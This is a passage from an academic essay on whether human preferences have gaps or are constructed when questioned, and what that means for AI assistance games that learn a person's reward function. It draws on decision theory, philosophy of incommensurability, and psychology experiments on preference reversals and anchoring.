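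Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, made this idea the basis of a proposal for AI. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred has a good reason not to just hand him box A. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was, and proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were.

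Yudkowsky named two ways in which this process could fail to give a clear answer. *Spread* is unpredictability in what the person would want, as when there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person wouldn't want the banana if she got it but would complain if she didn't. Ben could have both problems, since his reflection might end in either verdict and he might regret whichever option he took.

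Yudkowsky's definition of spread also covers both cases where the outcome depends on something already determined but unknown and cases where it depends on chance. The person's eventual preference could be discovered in the first kind of case, at least in principle, but in the second nothing about the person determines it yet. Yudkowsky's advice for large spread suits the second kind better, since he wants the AI to keep options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle are too great, a newly built AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps a similar restriction, under which the AI acts only to the extent that most people would predictably want the same things after extrapolation.

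### When the order of reflection matters

Defining a preference by reflection is difficult because there are many ways to reflect. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, compares people with an imaginary robot that makes paperclips and has its goal written in one place in its program. An engineer could give this robot more knowledge and intelligence while checking that the goal stayed the same. People have no such place to check, because their values, beliefs and habits of thought are mixed together. Reflection therefore has to produce a coherent set of values from the mixture, and different kinds of reflection could produce different sets.

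One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would change her too. Should her ideal reflection include reading it? She would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and an insight afterwards.

The order of experiences could matter as well. Suppose Ben spends a year working with people who have dementia and then a year with people who cannot recover from a bereavement. In the first year he comes to see forgetting as the loss of a self, and he interprets the second year in that light. If the years were reversed, he might come to see forgetting as a mercy. He would end up with the same information either way, but he would accept perfect memory in the first case and refuse it in the second, so there would be two answers to what he would choose after full reflection.

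Letting Ben choose how to reflect doesn't obviously help, because he may be just as torn about that. Leaving the choice to an idealised Ben is circular. The idealised Ben's approval is also too easy to get, as Carlsmith points out, since a process that changes someone's values can produce a person who approves of it.

Carlsmith also gives what seems to be the best reply, which is that the routes might converge. Nobody has shown that they don't, and the cases where they diverge are mostly imaginary. Even if they diverge in places, they may lead to many of the same conclusions. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible reflective selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake by his own standards even if those selves disagreed about much else. Most useful concepts have vague boundaries. For example, some people are bald even though no exact number of hairs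 separates them from everyone else.

This reply keeps most of what an assistant needs, but it concedes that there is not always a preference to discover. If every reasonable route of reflection leads Ben to refuse perfect memory, he has a preference in Harsanyi's sense, and an assistant can try to predict it. If reasonable routes lead to different verdicts, nothing decides between them, and the appeal to reflection returns to the description of Ben it was supposed to replace.

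A defender could say that Ben's preference is the verdict he reaches by the route he will actually take, and there is presumably a fact about which route that is. But Ben's assistant may recommend what he reads, whom he talks to, and in what order. If the route determines the verdict, the assistant would be helping to choose the preference it was built to learn.

### Four offers to a person with a gap

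Another defence is that a fully rational person must have complete preferences, and the idealised Ben is fully rational, so he must rank perfect memory against ordinary memory somehow. Gustafsson (2022) defends the first premise in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by her own standards.

The simplest version has two trades. Ben starts with ordinary memory and swaps it for perfect memory, since he doesn't rank perfect memory any lower. He then pays a fee worth 1 to swap back, since he has a gap between perfect memory and ordinary memory with a small fee. He ends up with what he started with, minus the fee. But he doesn't have to make the second trade, and Gustafsson argues that a careful person would refuse the first, because it can't lead to anything Ben prefers to what he has and might lead to something worse.

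Gustafsson's full argument turns this caution against him. Suppose that Ben knows in advance that he will get the following offers, and that the series stops as soon as he accepts one:

1. He can pay 1 and keep his memory as it is.
2. If he refused, he can pay 2 and keep his memory as it is.
3. If he refused again, he can have perfect memory for nothing.
4. If he refused that too, he can have perfect memory for a fee of 1. If he refuses this last offer, he keeps his memory as it is and pays nothing.

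Ben's gap covers a range of 18, so fees of 1 and 2 are too small to close it. He works backwards from the end. At the fourth offer he might pick either option, because he doesn't rank them. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave him with perfect memory and a fee, which is worse than free perfect memory, and couldn't leave him with anything he prefers to free perfect memory. So if he reaches the third offer and is cautious, he accepts it.

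The second offer is then a choice between paying 2 for ordinary memory and going on to get perfect memory for free. He has a gap here too and might do either. If he refuses the first offer, he might end up paying 2 instead of 1, and he can't end up with anything he prefers to paying 1, so caution favors accepting. He pays 1 to keep his memory as it is, when he could have kept it for nothing by refusing all four offers.

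The standard reply is that Ben can protect himself by never taking an option that is worse than one he has already passed up. This rule forbids him from taking perfect memory with a fee at the fourth offer, because he has just passed up perfect memory without one. It also forbids him from paying 2 at the second offer, because he has just declined to pay 1. So if he refuses the first offer, he is certain to end up with either ordinary or perfect memory and pay nothing for it, which means he has no reason to pay 1. The rule also stops the two-trade version, because once Ben has given up free ordinary memory, he will not pay to get it back.

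Gustafsson grants that a rule of this kind would block the argument if rationality required Ben to stick to it, but he denies that rationality requires this. In his view, a rational person considers only the options still available. By the time Ben faces the later choice, his earlier chance to have ordinary memory for nothing is "just a sunk cost".

The charge of sunk costs is convincing when looking back makes someone choose what she likes less. A person who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket gives up an evening she would have enjoyed more. Ben makes no such sacrifice, because his preferences allow either option at the later choice and he uses his history only to pick between them. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz raises a different objection to the argument, which Gustafsson discusses. Rabinowicz represents a person with gaps as undecided between several complete rankings.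 The first trade in the simple pump is acceptable on one of Ben's rankings and the second on the other, but the two trades together are unacceptable on both. So a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Gustafsson answers that a requirement on the whole series would give Ben no guidance at any particular moment. The rule about passed-up options is the stronger reply to the argument because it does guide him.

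Someone who follows the rule begins to resemble a person with complete preferences. After passing up free ordinary memory, Ben acts as if he preferred perfect memory to ordinary memory with a fee. If he passed up enough options, his behaviour might eventually show no gaps in his preferences. But the resulting ranking would depend on which offers came first, so an assistant could not have discovered it beforehand.

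Even a successful money-pump argument would not establish the view, because it would show that Ben ought to have a ranking, not that he has one. It also wouldn't favour any particular ranking, since he would be safe from these trades whether he valued perfect memory at +10, −8 or 0.

Gustafsson has a helpful answer to a related worry, that no human mind could hold a ranking of every possible pair of options. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank options when one compares them. Similarly, a calculator doesn't store every sum, but it has a procedure for finding any of them. On this account, Ana could have a preference about a state she has never considered. But a calculator's procedure gives the same sum regardless of earlier calculations. If Ben's answer depends on which year of his life came first, he doesn't have a procedure like that.

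### The assumption as an approximation

A designer can accept all these objections and still build an assistance game. The modest version of the view treats the true reward function as a useful approximation. Real people's preferences may have gaps, but a model that assumes they have none might still produce a good assistant. The designer can judge the model by how well the assistant works.

There are good reasons to assume, at least as an approximation, that there is always a preference to discover. Assistance games have already produced a machine that can help build a house from a plan it hasn't seen, and the bandit experiments show that the approach can be extended to people who are still finding out what they like. Russell also suggests a reason to think the approximation is best where it matters most. In the passage that Gardels quotes, he says that the survival of the human race is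 not a moral dilemma. Real dilemmas, he says, have good arguments on both sides, and machines could settle most of them "the wrong way (whatever that is)" without catastrophe. He seems to allow, in the brackets, that some dilemmas have no right answer. If people mostly lack preferences where the options are roughly balanced, a machine that invents a ranking there will usually do little harm.

"Usually" does not cover cases like Ben's, where his standards are far apart and the change would be permanent. An assistant that treated him as having a single hidden value could commit him for life to something that one of his standards strongly opposes. Such choices may be a small share of what assistants do, but they are most likely to come up in novel states.

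Judging by results is also difficult here. Chan and colleagues could measure the 3.95 points lost to a wrong assumption because they had written the simulated person's rewards. Nobody can do this for Ben, since there is no true reward to compare with. A designer could check whether the assistant reaches the same conclusion about him when it raises the considerations in a different order, which would reveal some of the path dependence that Carlsmith describes. Asking Ben afterwards whether he was glad of the choice would work less well, because if he is muddled in Yudkowsky's sense, he would complain about either option.

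## The view that human preferences have gaps

On the opposing view, the ranking that Ben's assistant is looking for doesn't exist. The assistant could learn everything about Ben, including what he would say about perfect memory after any conversation or course of reading, and still not find one. People who hold this view accept that Ben has plenty of other preferences. They claim only that a person's preferences leave some pairs of options unranked.

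### Aumann's doubt about completeness

Economists have often treated completeness as part of being rational, but Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a version of utility theory without it. Aumann thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms. People break the other axioms too, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as a standard to aim at.

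In one of Aumann's examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the gamble if the chances are reversed. She is unwilling to name the exact chance of tea at which the gamble becomes as good as the cocoa. If she had a utility function, there would be exactly one such point between 25% and 75%, but Aumann saw no reason why rationality should require her to have such a point.

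Aumann also mentioned highly hypothetical choices, which a person will never face and may feel unable to decide honestly. Whether to have perfect memory is such a choice until somebody can offer it, and the choice would be no easier then.

This argument is about what rationality requires, so it conflicts directly with the money-pump argument. It doesn't show that anyone has a gap, because the cocoa drinker might have an exact break-even point that she can't detect. Whether she does depends on what a gap is, and philosophers disagree about that.

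### What a gap might be

Most of these philosophers discuss which option is better, and only indirectly which one a person prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Wlodek Rabinowicz on which, for some pairs of options, it is reasonable to prefer either one. On that account, Ben could have a firm preference even if neither kind of memory was better for him. But a preference, as defined here, is a ranking all things considered, and someone who has considered everything and concluded that neither option is better has little basis for ranking them.

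Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Raz's example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Raz argues that incommensurability is sometimes part of what it is to value something. Someone offered a large sum to leave her spouse for a month may be indignant because, Raz argues, having that kind of relationship requires refusing to compare companionship with money. Raz thinks people who take the money have chosen a different kind of life and are not acting against reason. They would be acting against reason if companionship were worth more than any sum, so Raz is not claiming that it is.

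Learning more about the indignant spouse could not close this gap, because she has no hidden exchange rate between her marriage and money. The gap could close if she came to see marriage differently. Ruth Chang objects that incommensurability then depends on which social conventions a person takes part in. Her objection matters for novel states, because no social convention yet involves refusing to trade perfect memory for other things. Raz's argument about marriage therefore gives little support to Ben's gap, which is more like the choice between two careers.

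Chang thinks the options in such a choice are comparable, but in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Her argument, adapted to Ben, starts with a version of perfect memory so expensive that he clearly prefers the memory he has. A fee of 11 is enough, since it lowers perfect memory to −1 on one standard and −19 on the other. Then the fee is lowered a penny at a time. It seems odd that taking a penny off the fee could stop Ben from being able to compare the two options. If it never does, then perfect memory without a fee is still comparable with ordinary memory. Since neither is better and they are not equal, they must be on a par.

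Luke Elson has asked whether this is just the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to matter but removing enough grains does. With Ben's numbers, the penny that takes the fee below 10 does matter.

If Chang is right, full information would show Ben that the options are on a par, but it would not help him rank them. She thinks that when the reasons people find in their situation do not settle a choice, they can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. Ben might commit to being someone who forgets nothing, and he would then have a preference that his assistant could not have found earlier.

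John Broome attributes the same cases to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help, because "bald" has no exact boundary. "Better" may also have several acceptable precise meanings. Perfect memory is better for Ben under one of these meanings and worse under another, but under every one of them, either one option is better or the two are equal. Broome can therefore accept that any two options are comparable while denying that there is a definite answer about how these two compare.

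An advantage of Broome's account is that it allows for degrees. With a bonus of 7, perfect memory comes out better unless nearly all the weight goes to Ben's worry about grief and old quarrels. We would expect Ben to feel much closer to accepting perfect memory than he did without the bonus, and on this account he is closer, because more of the precise meanings favour it.

Chang replies that stipulation can settle a question of vagueness, but not a question like Ben's. If a form requires an answer, its designer can stipulate how few hairs count as bald, and that settles the matter. If Ben stipulated that the better life is the one he remembers most of, he would still wonder whether to accept perfect memory. Chang's reply seems right about the word "better", but it is less convincing if the vagueness lies in what Ben wants, since no stipulation about words could change that. Broome also argues,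 more ambitiously, that vagueness leaves no room for gaps of any other kind. This argument relies on a principle to which critics have found many counterexamples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

Whichever of these accounts is right, more facts about Ben would not give him a ranking. Derek Parfit, who defended a similar idea of imprecise value, wrote that the imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

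Some philosophers still hold that apparent gaps are only ignorance, so enough facts would close them all. For this to be true of Ben, there would have to be an exact bonus, to the penny, at which he starts to prefer perfect memory, and something about him would have to determine it. His two standards don't determine it, and reflection might not either if its outcome depends on the order of his experiences. A fact that nobody can find could determine it, but it's hard to say what kind of fact that would be, which seems to me the best reason to think some gaps are real.

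### Replacing one number with a set

Economists have developed alternatives to using a single probability distribution or a single utility function. Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* dropped completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty. *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (Bewley 2011) describes a person who holds a set of probability distributions and leaves the status quo only if the change has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set.

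This fits the person who wanted to ask a neurologist whether perfect memory would keep grief as sharp as on its first day. Suppose it is worth +10 to her if grief still fades and −8 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability that grief fades. The expected value of perfect memory is

10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8

which is above zero when p is above 4/9. But the evidence is so thin that she can say only that p is between 0.3 and 0.6. The expected value could then be anything from −2.6 to +2.8, so the distributions disagree and she keeps the memory she has. A study that raised the lower limit to 0.5 would make every expected value positive, and she would accept.

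In Bewley's model, a person prefers one option to another only when it is better under every probability distribution she considers. When the distributions rank the options differently, Bewley assumes separately that she keeps what she has, which he calls inertia.

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls her condition indecisiveness in beliefs and distinguishes it from indecisiveness in tastes. Ben is indecisive in his tastes, so no study of memory would resolve his indecision.

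The equivalent theory for tastes took longer to develop. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory, remarked that a theory without completeness was possible if utility had many dimensions, but they set it aside as "more complicated and less satisfactory". *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) showed how to represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. Manolo (2002), a manuscript with the same title and a matching abstract, gives the full proof.

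The theorem is about lotteries, which give each of several prizes with some probability. Write p ≽ q for "p is at least as good as q". The assumptions are:

- **Order.** Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and ≽ is transitive. It need not be complete.
- **Independence.** If p ≽ q, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the ranking unchanged.
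- **Continuity.** If pₙ ≽ qₙ at every step of a sequence, and the two lotteries approach p and q, then p ≽ q.
- **Prizes.** The prizes form a compact metric space. Any finite list of prizes qualifies.

Given the conditions on order and prizes, independence and continuity hold exactly when there is a set 𝒰 of continuous utility functions such that

p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in 𝒰

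Here E_p[u] is the expected utility of lottery p according to u. The person prefers p to q when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every function in 𝒰 and higher under at least one. She has a gap when p has the higher expected utility under one function and q has the higher expected utility under another. If 𝒰 contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility theory.

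Ben meets these conditions if he applies each of his standards consistently to gambles. Perfect memory is worth +10 on u₁ and −8 on u₂, and both functions give ordinary memory 0 and count a bonus at face value. The two functions rank perfect and ordinary memory in opposite orders, with or without a small bonus for perfect memory, but both rank perfect memory higher with the bonus than without it. This doesn't violate transitivity, because a gap isn't a ranking and doesn't carry over from one pair of options to the next.

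Ben might object to treating options only as chances of prizes. Suppose a coin toss will decide which memory he has. The bonus plan gives him perfect memory on heads and ordinary memory on tails, with a bonus of 0.5 either way. The plain plan gives him ordinary memory on heads and perfect memory on tails, with no bonus. However the coin lands, he doesn't rank what one plan would give him against what the other would. Yet the bonus plan scores higher under both u₁ (5.5 against 5) and u₂ (−3.5 against −4), so the theorem implies that he prefers it. Caspar Hare, who devised a puzzle of this form, also thinks one should take the bonus. The theorem doesn't cover a person who lacks this preference, because she must care about something besides the chances of each prize.

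More than one set of functions can represent the same preferences, within limits. A designer can multiply a function by a positive number, add a constant to it, or add weighted averages of the functions to the set without changing the preferences. So Ben's two values, +10 and −8, describe the same preferences as the whole range between them. That range includes +1, the even average that Ben doesn't use. Including it doesn't change the preferences, because the average agrees with u₁ and u₂ whenever they agree, and when they disagree there is already a gap.

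Aumann had looked for something simpler, a single function that never contradicts the person's preferences. Whenever she prefers p to q, the function gives p a higher number, but a higher number doesn't always mean that she has a preference. Manolo proves that such a function exists under the theorem's assumptions, and notes that nobody can recover the person's preferences from it. For Ben, the average of his two standards is such a function, but the same function would also fit his preferences if he slightly preferred perfect memory.

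An assistant that maximised this average would never choose something that Ben ranks below an available alternative. This supports using a single reward function as an approximation. But the assistant could not tell when it was carrying out Ben's preference and when it was making the choice for him.

### Gaps from conflict and gaps from silence

Ben has a gap because his standards conflict. Someone else might have one because none of her standards applies.

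Suppose an assistant offers to merge Cora's memories with a stranger's, so that each of them remembers both lives as her own. Cora cares a great deal about privacy and about loyalty to her family. She has always understood privacy as concerning what other people know about her, but she can't say whether the stranger would still count as another person, or whether the stranger's parents would become her family. She doesn't know how to apply either standard here, so her difficulty isn't a conflict between them.

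Philosophers call an extreme version of this "noncomparability". The number four and the colour blue, for example, are noncomparable in tastiness because tastiness doesn't apply to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the literature gives such cases little attention because they seem to have no practical interest. A gap in preferences about a merger could matter in practice, since somebody might have to decide about the merger.

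People probably rarely face a choice to which none of their preferences apply. Cora can still ask whether the procedure hurts and what it costs, and a high enough price might decide the matter for her. But she has no basis for answering the questions she cares most about.

A set of utility functions suits Ben well because each function corresponds to a standard he holds. It's less clear what a designer should put in the set for Cora. One option is to include only the standards that apply, such as pain and cost, and to give the merger itself no value. If the procedure were free and painless, every function would then rate merging and not merging equally. Cora would count as indifferent, so a benefit as small as a free coffee would decide whether she should share her memory with a stranger.

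The designer could instead include functions that give the merger every possible value, from hugely good to hugely bad. This produces a gap, and the theorem allows it because it requires only that preferences form a consistent pattern, whatever standards lie behind them. But no bonus would then be large enough to give Cora a preference. The designer could prevent this by limiting the range, but the limit would come from the designer rather than from Cora. The set would also wrongly make Cora look torn between an enormous gain and an enormous loss.

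The difference affects what an assistant could usefully ask. It could ask Ben what his standards are and how much is at stake on each. Cora would first have to work out what privacy means for someone with a shared past. She might end up with a conflict like Ben's, for instance by deciding that privacy means both keeping secrets from outsiders, which the merger would allow, and having a past of her own, which it would not.

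### Gaps in the alignment literature

Several writers on AI alignment argue that human preferences really are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the missing rankings "preferential gaps" and conclude that utility functions can at best approximate what people prefer. They cite Peter Eckersley's 2018 work to support the objection that using a utility function means assuming there are no such gaps.

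They suggest several replacements, including rewards with more than one dimension and utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers. Intervals alone can cause an assistant to miss a preference. Suppose an assistant stores only the interval from −8 to +10 for perfect memory, and treats one option as preferred only if its whole interval lies above the other's. Perfect memory with a bonus of 0.5 has the interval from −7.5 to +10.5, which overlaps the first, so the assistant would conclude that Ben has no preference between getting the bonus and not getting it. A set of utility functions avoids this mistake because each function compares the two options directly.

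Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against simply listing every comparison a person would make, because the list would be enormous and would give little guidance in a new situation. They propose to model a human decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately. She then weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, leaving some pairs of options unranked, and finally decides what to do. Ben gets stuck at the second stage, when he tries to weigh his evaluations. Cora gets stuck at the first, because she can't evaluate the merger by her values. Unlike a bare set of utilities, a model that kept the stages separate could represent this difference.

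Spizzirri has a more fundamental criticism of assistance games. They represent a machine's uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not uncertainty about whether she has one at all. Spizzirri thinks it is wrong to assume that she does, and relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that people have many basic values with no common measure. When such values conflict, Spizzirri writes, "there is no right weighting to know".

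The distinction is important, and it holds even if Berlin is wrong. But Berlin's view doesn't by itself show that gaps exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that someone can have several values and still be able to rank their options. A nurse can value both money and free time and know exactly how much overtime she wants. Pluralism allows for gaps, but we need cases like the choice between two careers to make them plausible. A later section discusses the experimental evidence.

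### Whether a set only moves the assumption

Benavoli and colleagues rebuild the assistance game so that the human can have several utility functions, all of which the machine has to learn. One objection is that the machine's design still assumes there is one right answer to find, though the answer is now a hidden set instead of a hidden number.

The objection is correct, but replacing a single θ with a set still has two benefits. First, an assistant can be uncertain whether its user has a single value for perfect memory, which is the uncertainty that Spizzirri finds missing. For example, it might give a 40% chance to her valuing perfect memory at +10, a 40% chance to her valuing it at −8, and a 20% chance to her judging it by both standards, as Ben does. Second, the assumption is weaker, because a set doesn't require a fact about how Ben ranks the two options. It requires only a fact about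 whether he ranks them, and it is a fact that he does not.

An assistant can easily lose this advantage by averaging too much. Averaging over the three possibilities makes sense, because exactly one of them is true. But if the assistant also averages Ben's two standards to get +1, its estimate for perfect memory becomes

0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) + 0.2 × 1 = 1

This is the same figure that Ana's assistant started with, and it would lead to the same decision.

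Treating the set as a fixed unknown is harmless when its exact limits don't affect the decision. With the numbers given, Ben's gap ends at a bonus of 8. It's hard to believe that he has no ranking at 7.99 and a clear one at 8.01, so using a set replaces one implausibly exact switching point with two. But if the actual bonus is 0.5 or 30, it doesn't matter whether the gap ends at 7 or 9. A designer can check this by moving the limits a little and seeing whether the assistant's recommendation changes. Where the limits do matter, it may be possible to measure them. Karni and Vierø define measures of how incomplete a person's preferences are and describe ways to elicit these measures that give the person an incentive to answer honestly. Such measurements make most sense for choices where a person's hesitation is stable enough that a second measurement would give much the same result.

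A designer could ask Ben how he would like conflicts between his standards to be resolved, but he may have no principle for resolving them, and the question could leave him just as stuck. Spizzirri objects more generally that a preference about how to resolve conflicts is itself a value and can conflict with others of its kind, so the questions would go on forever or stop at an arbitrary point. This seems too strong as a general claim. A parent may be quite sure that her child's health comes before her career, and asking her about that would settle many of her choices.

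Assuming that a person has a settled set of standards does harm when there is none to find. Cora has no standards that apply to the merger, so any the assistant ascribes to her are largely guesses about what she might adopt. Its questions could also affect which standards she adopts. If it compares the merger to a marriage, she may start to think about loyalty and decide against it, whereas a comparison to reading a very long autobiography may make her curious and want to go ahead. An assistant that assumed her standards were fixed in advance would record either answer as a discovery about Cora, even though its own comparison had helped to produce it.

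## The view that preferences are made when the question is asked

Cora's answer about merging her memories depended partly on what her assistant compared the merger to. On a third view of human preferences, this is normal for unfamiliar questions. A person often has no definite preference until someone asks, and she forms one while working out what to say. Psychologists call this a constructed preference.

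People who hold this view can agree that people lack preferences about some things. They add that asking a question can create a preference, at least for a while, and that the question's wording affects which preference forms.

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Someone who has a preference but may misjudge it is like the first umpire. The human in an assistance game is like the second, because she knows θ. Slovic thinks people are most like the third when a choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as one about a career or surgery.

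### Which questions have ready answers

Baruch Fischhoff's "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" (1991) describes a range of positions. At one extreme, people have a ready answer to any question that a researcher puts clearly. At the other, they have only a few basic values and have to work out what those imply for each new question. Ready answers are more likely when the topic is familiar and has few consequences, and when the person has lived with those consequences before. Perfect memory matters a great deal to Ben, but as a topic it meets none of these conditions.

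An interviewer should add as little as possible when someone already has an answer, because the main danger is distorting it. If the person has to work her answer out, adding too little is also a danger, because she may reply before she has thought about what is at stake.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, describe a similar range for prices. People buy groceries all the time and can easily say what they are worth. They have less practice with cars and homes, and none with wilderness or clean air. Gregory and colleagues criticise surveys that ask people how much they would pay to protect nature. They believe people care strongly about nature but have no dollar figure in mind for it.

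Gregory and colleagues describe a study that asked people how serious a loss to society various kinds of death were, compared with a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, but the two groups gave almost the same multiples. The first group rated an alcohol-related death at 0.91 times the standard and the second at 0.89, and across 34 causes of death the two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.94. Taken literally, the first group valued the alcohol-related death at $910,000 and the second at $8,900. The respondents seem to have had firm views about which deaths were worse but no view about what the losses were worth in dollars, though Gregory and colleagues allow that there may be other explanations.

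### Two bets worth nine chips

Some of the strongest evidence for construction comes from gambling. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered pairs of bets to people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents. One pair was:

- **Safe bet:** an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- **Long shot:** a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

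Both bets are worth exactly 9 chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and about 88% asked more for the long shot. Among people who had chosen the safe bet, 87% asked more for the long shot, so they preferred the safe bet judging by their choices but the long shot judging by their prices.

Slovic recounts how economists tried to make these preference reversals disappear. David Grether and Charles Plott drew up thirteen possible objections, including the worry that people behave oddly around psychologists, and designed experiments to address them, but the reversals remained. Two later teams eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

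Later experiments traced most reversals to the price people put on the long shot. When offered a choice between the bet and a sum of money somewhat smaller than that price, they took the money. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the size of the prize, because both are in dollars. When the prizes were things like a dinner for two, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

Choosing has its own peculiarities, so someone who thinks there is always a preference to discover cannot simply blame pricing and trust people's choices instead. In another study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. People who are choosing give more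 weight to whichever consideration seems most important, while filling in a figure makes people think about amounts, and neither method is obviously the one that distorts the answer.

The market experiments don't show whether people have preferences before they are asked. People who stop reversing their choices under penalties may have discovered what they wanted, or they may have settled on an answer because changing it had become expensive.

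### Survey answers that change as if at random

The political scientist Philip Converse found a different kind of instability in interviews that put the same political questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. His paper "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964) reports that, on a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected by chance.

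When people change their minds gradually, the changes add up, so their answers should differ more after four years than after two. But on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 ones. Converse concluded that a small group had fixed opinions and everyone else answered as if by tossing a coin, so a longer wait made no difference. He called the second group's answers nonattitudes.

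Under this model, if thirteen out of twenty people gave matching answers, six would have a fixed opinion and seven of the other fourteen would have matched by luck.

Later work has confirmed that individual answers are unstable, but it has weakened Converse's explanation. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern even if everyone had a stable opinion. If each answer contains a fresh random error, answers four years apart will differ no more than answers two years apart. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad issue. The averages were much more stable than the single answers, which is hard to explain if most people answered at random.

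John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) offered an account between the two, in which people hold several considerations, often conflicting ones, and answer from whichever come to mind. This would describe Ben well. If an interviewer asked him every two years about perfect memory, he might say yes, then no, then yes again, even though neither of his standards had changed.

### Prices that start from a random number

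Some constructed answers last longer. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether she would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then the most she would pay for it. Some of the purchases were real, so the students had reason to answer honestly.

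The students' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for every product. Students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth would pay $16 on average for the keyboard, and students whose numbers were in the highest fifth would pay $56. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they valued more without knowing how much they valued either.

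The second experiment used something with no market price. At MIT, 132 participants listened to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. One group then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, a second group considered the same for 50 cents, and a third was not asked. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, under rules that made honesty the best strategy. The average was 60 cents after the 50-cent question, 40 cents after the 10-cent question, and 44 cents with no question.

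These people had just heard the sound, so they knew what it was like. Across their experiments, Ariely and colleagues found that more experience did not reduce the effect of the first number, though people's prices still changed consistently with the amount or quality of the product.

They propose that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If a seller asks $25 for the ordinary wine, her range doesn't determine her answer, but she has to give one. Once she has said yes, she will value the rare wine at more than $25, because it is better. Her later answers are therefore consistent with a first answer that was largely arbitrary.

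The size of the effect has not held up well. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis) used the same manipulation and found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. Another team reported failing to replicate the effect, but *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013) argues that that team's results were entirely consistent with the original ones. The evidence for anchoring is stronger when people estimate facts, such as how many African countries belong to the United Nations.

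We therefore can't assume that a stray number can usually triple what someone will pay. The null result for lotteries may be because people can calculate with the odds and prizes instead of relying only on the anchor. Nobody can do that for perfect memory, so these experiments are limited evidence about Ben.

### Why orderly answers are weak evidence

Even if anchors are weak, Ariely and colleagues have a point that orderly behaviour need not reflect underlying preferences. Economists often infer such preferences from patterns like people buying less of something when its price rises. But Gary Becker showed in 1962 that shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would also buy less of it, because a higher price leaves fewer affordable baskets that contain much of it.

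An assistant could make the same mistake in a conversation. One yes from Ana raised her assistant's probability of +10 from 0.50 to 0.70. Suppose an assistant that reasons the same way asks Ben about perfect memory five times in different words, and he says yes every time. If it treats the answers as independent, the probability rises to about 0.99. But Ben may have said yes at first because he had to say something, then repeated it because he had already said it.

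A designer could allow for this by modelling how later answers depend on the first. The assistant would then have to ask how likely Ben's consistency was under each explanation. Suppose it gives consistent answers a probability of 0.95 if he had a preference all along and 0.90 if his first answer created one. If the assistant thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand, his consistency raises the probability of an earlier preference only to

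(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51

Inconsistent answers don't settle the matter either, as Achen's objection to Converse shows. The next section discusses tests that might do better.

### How a person makes a preference

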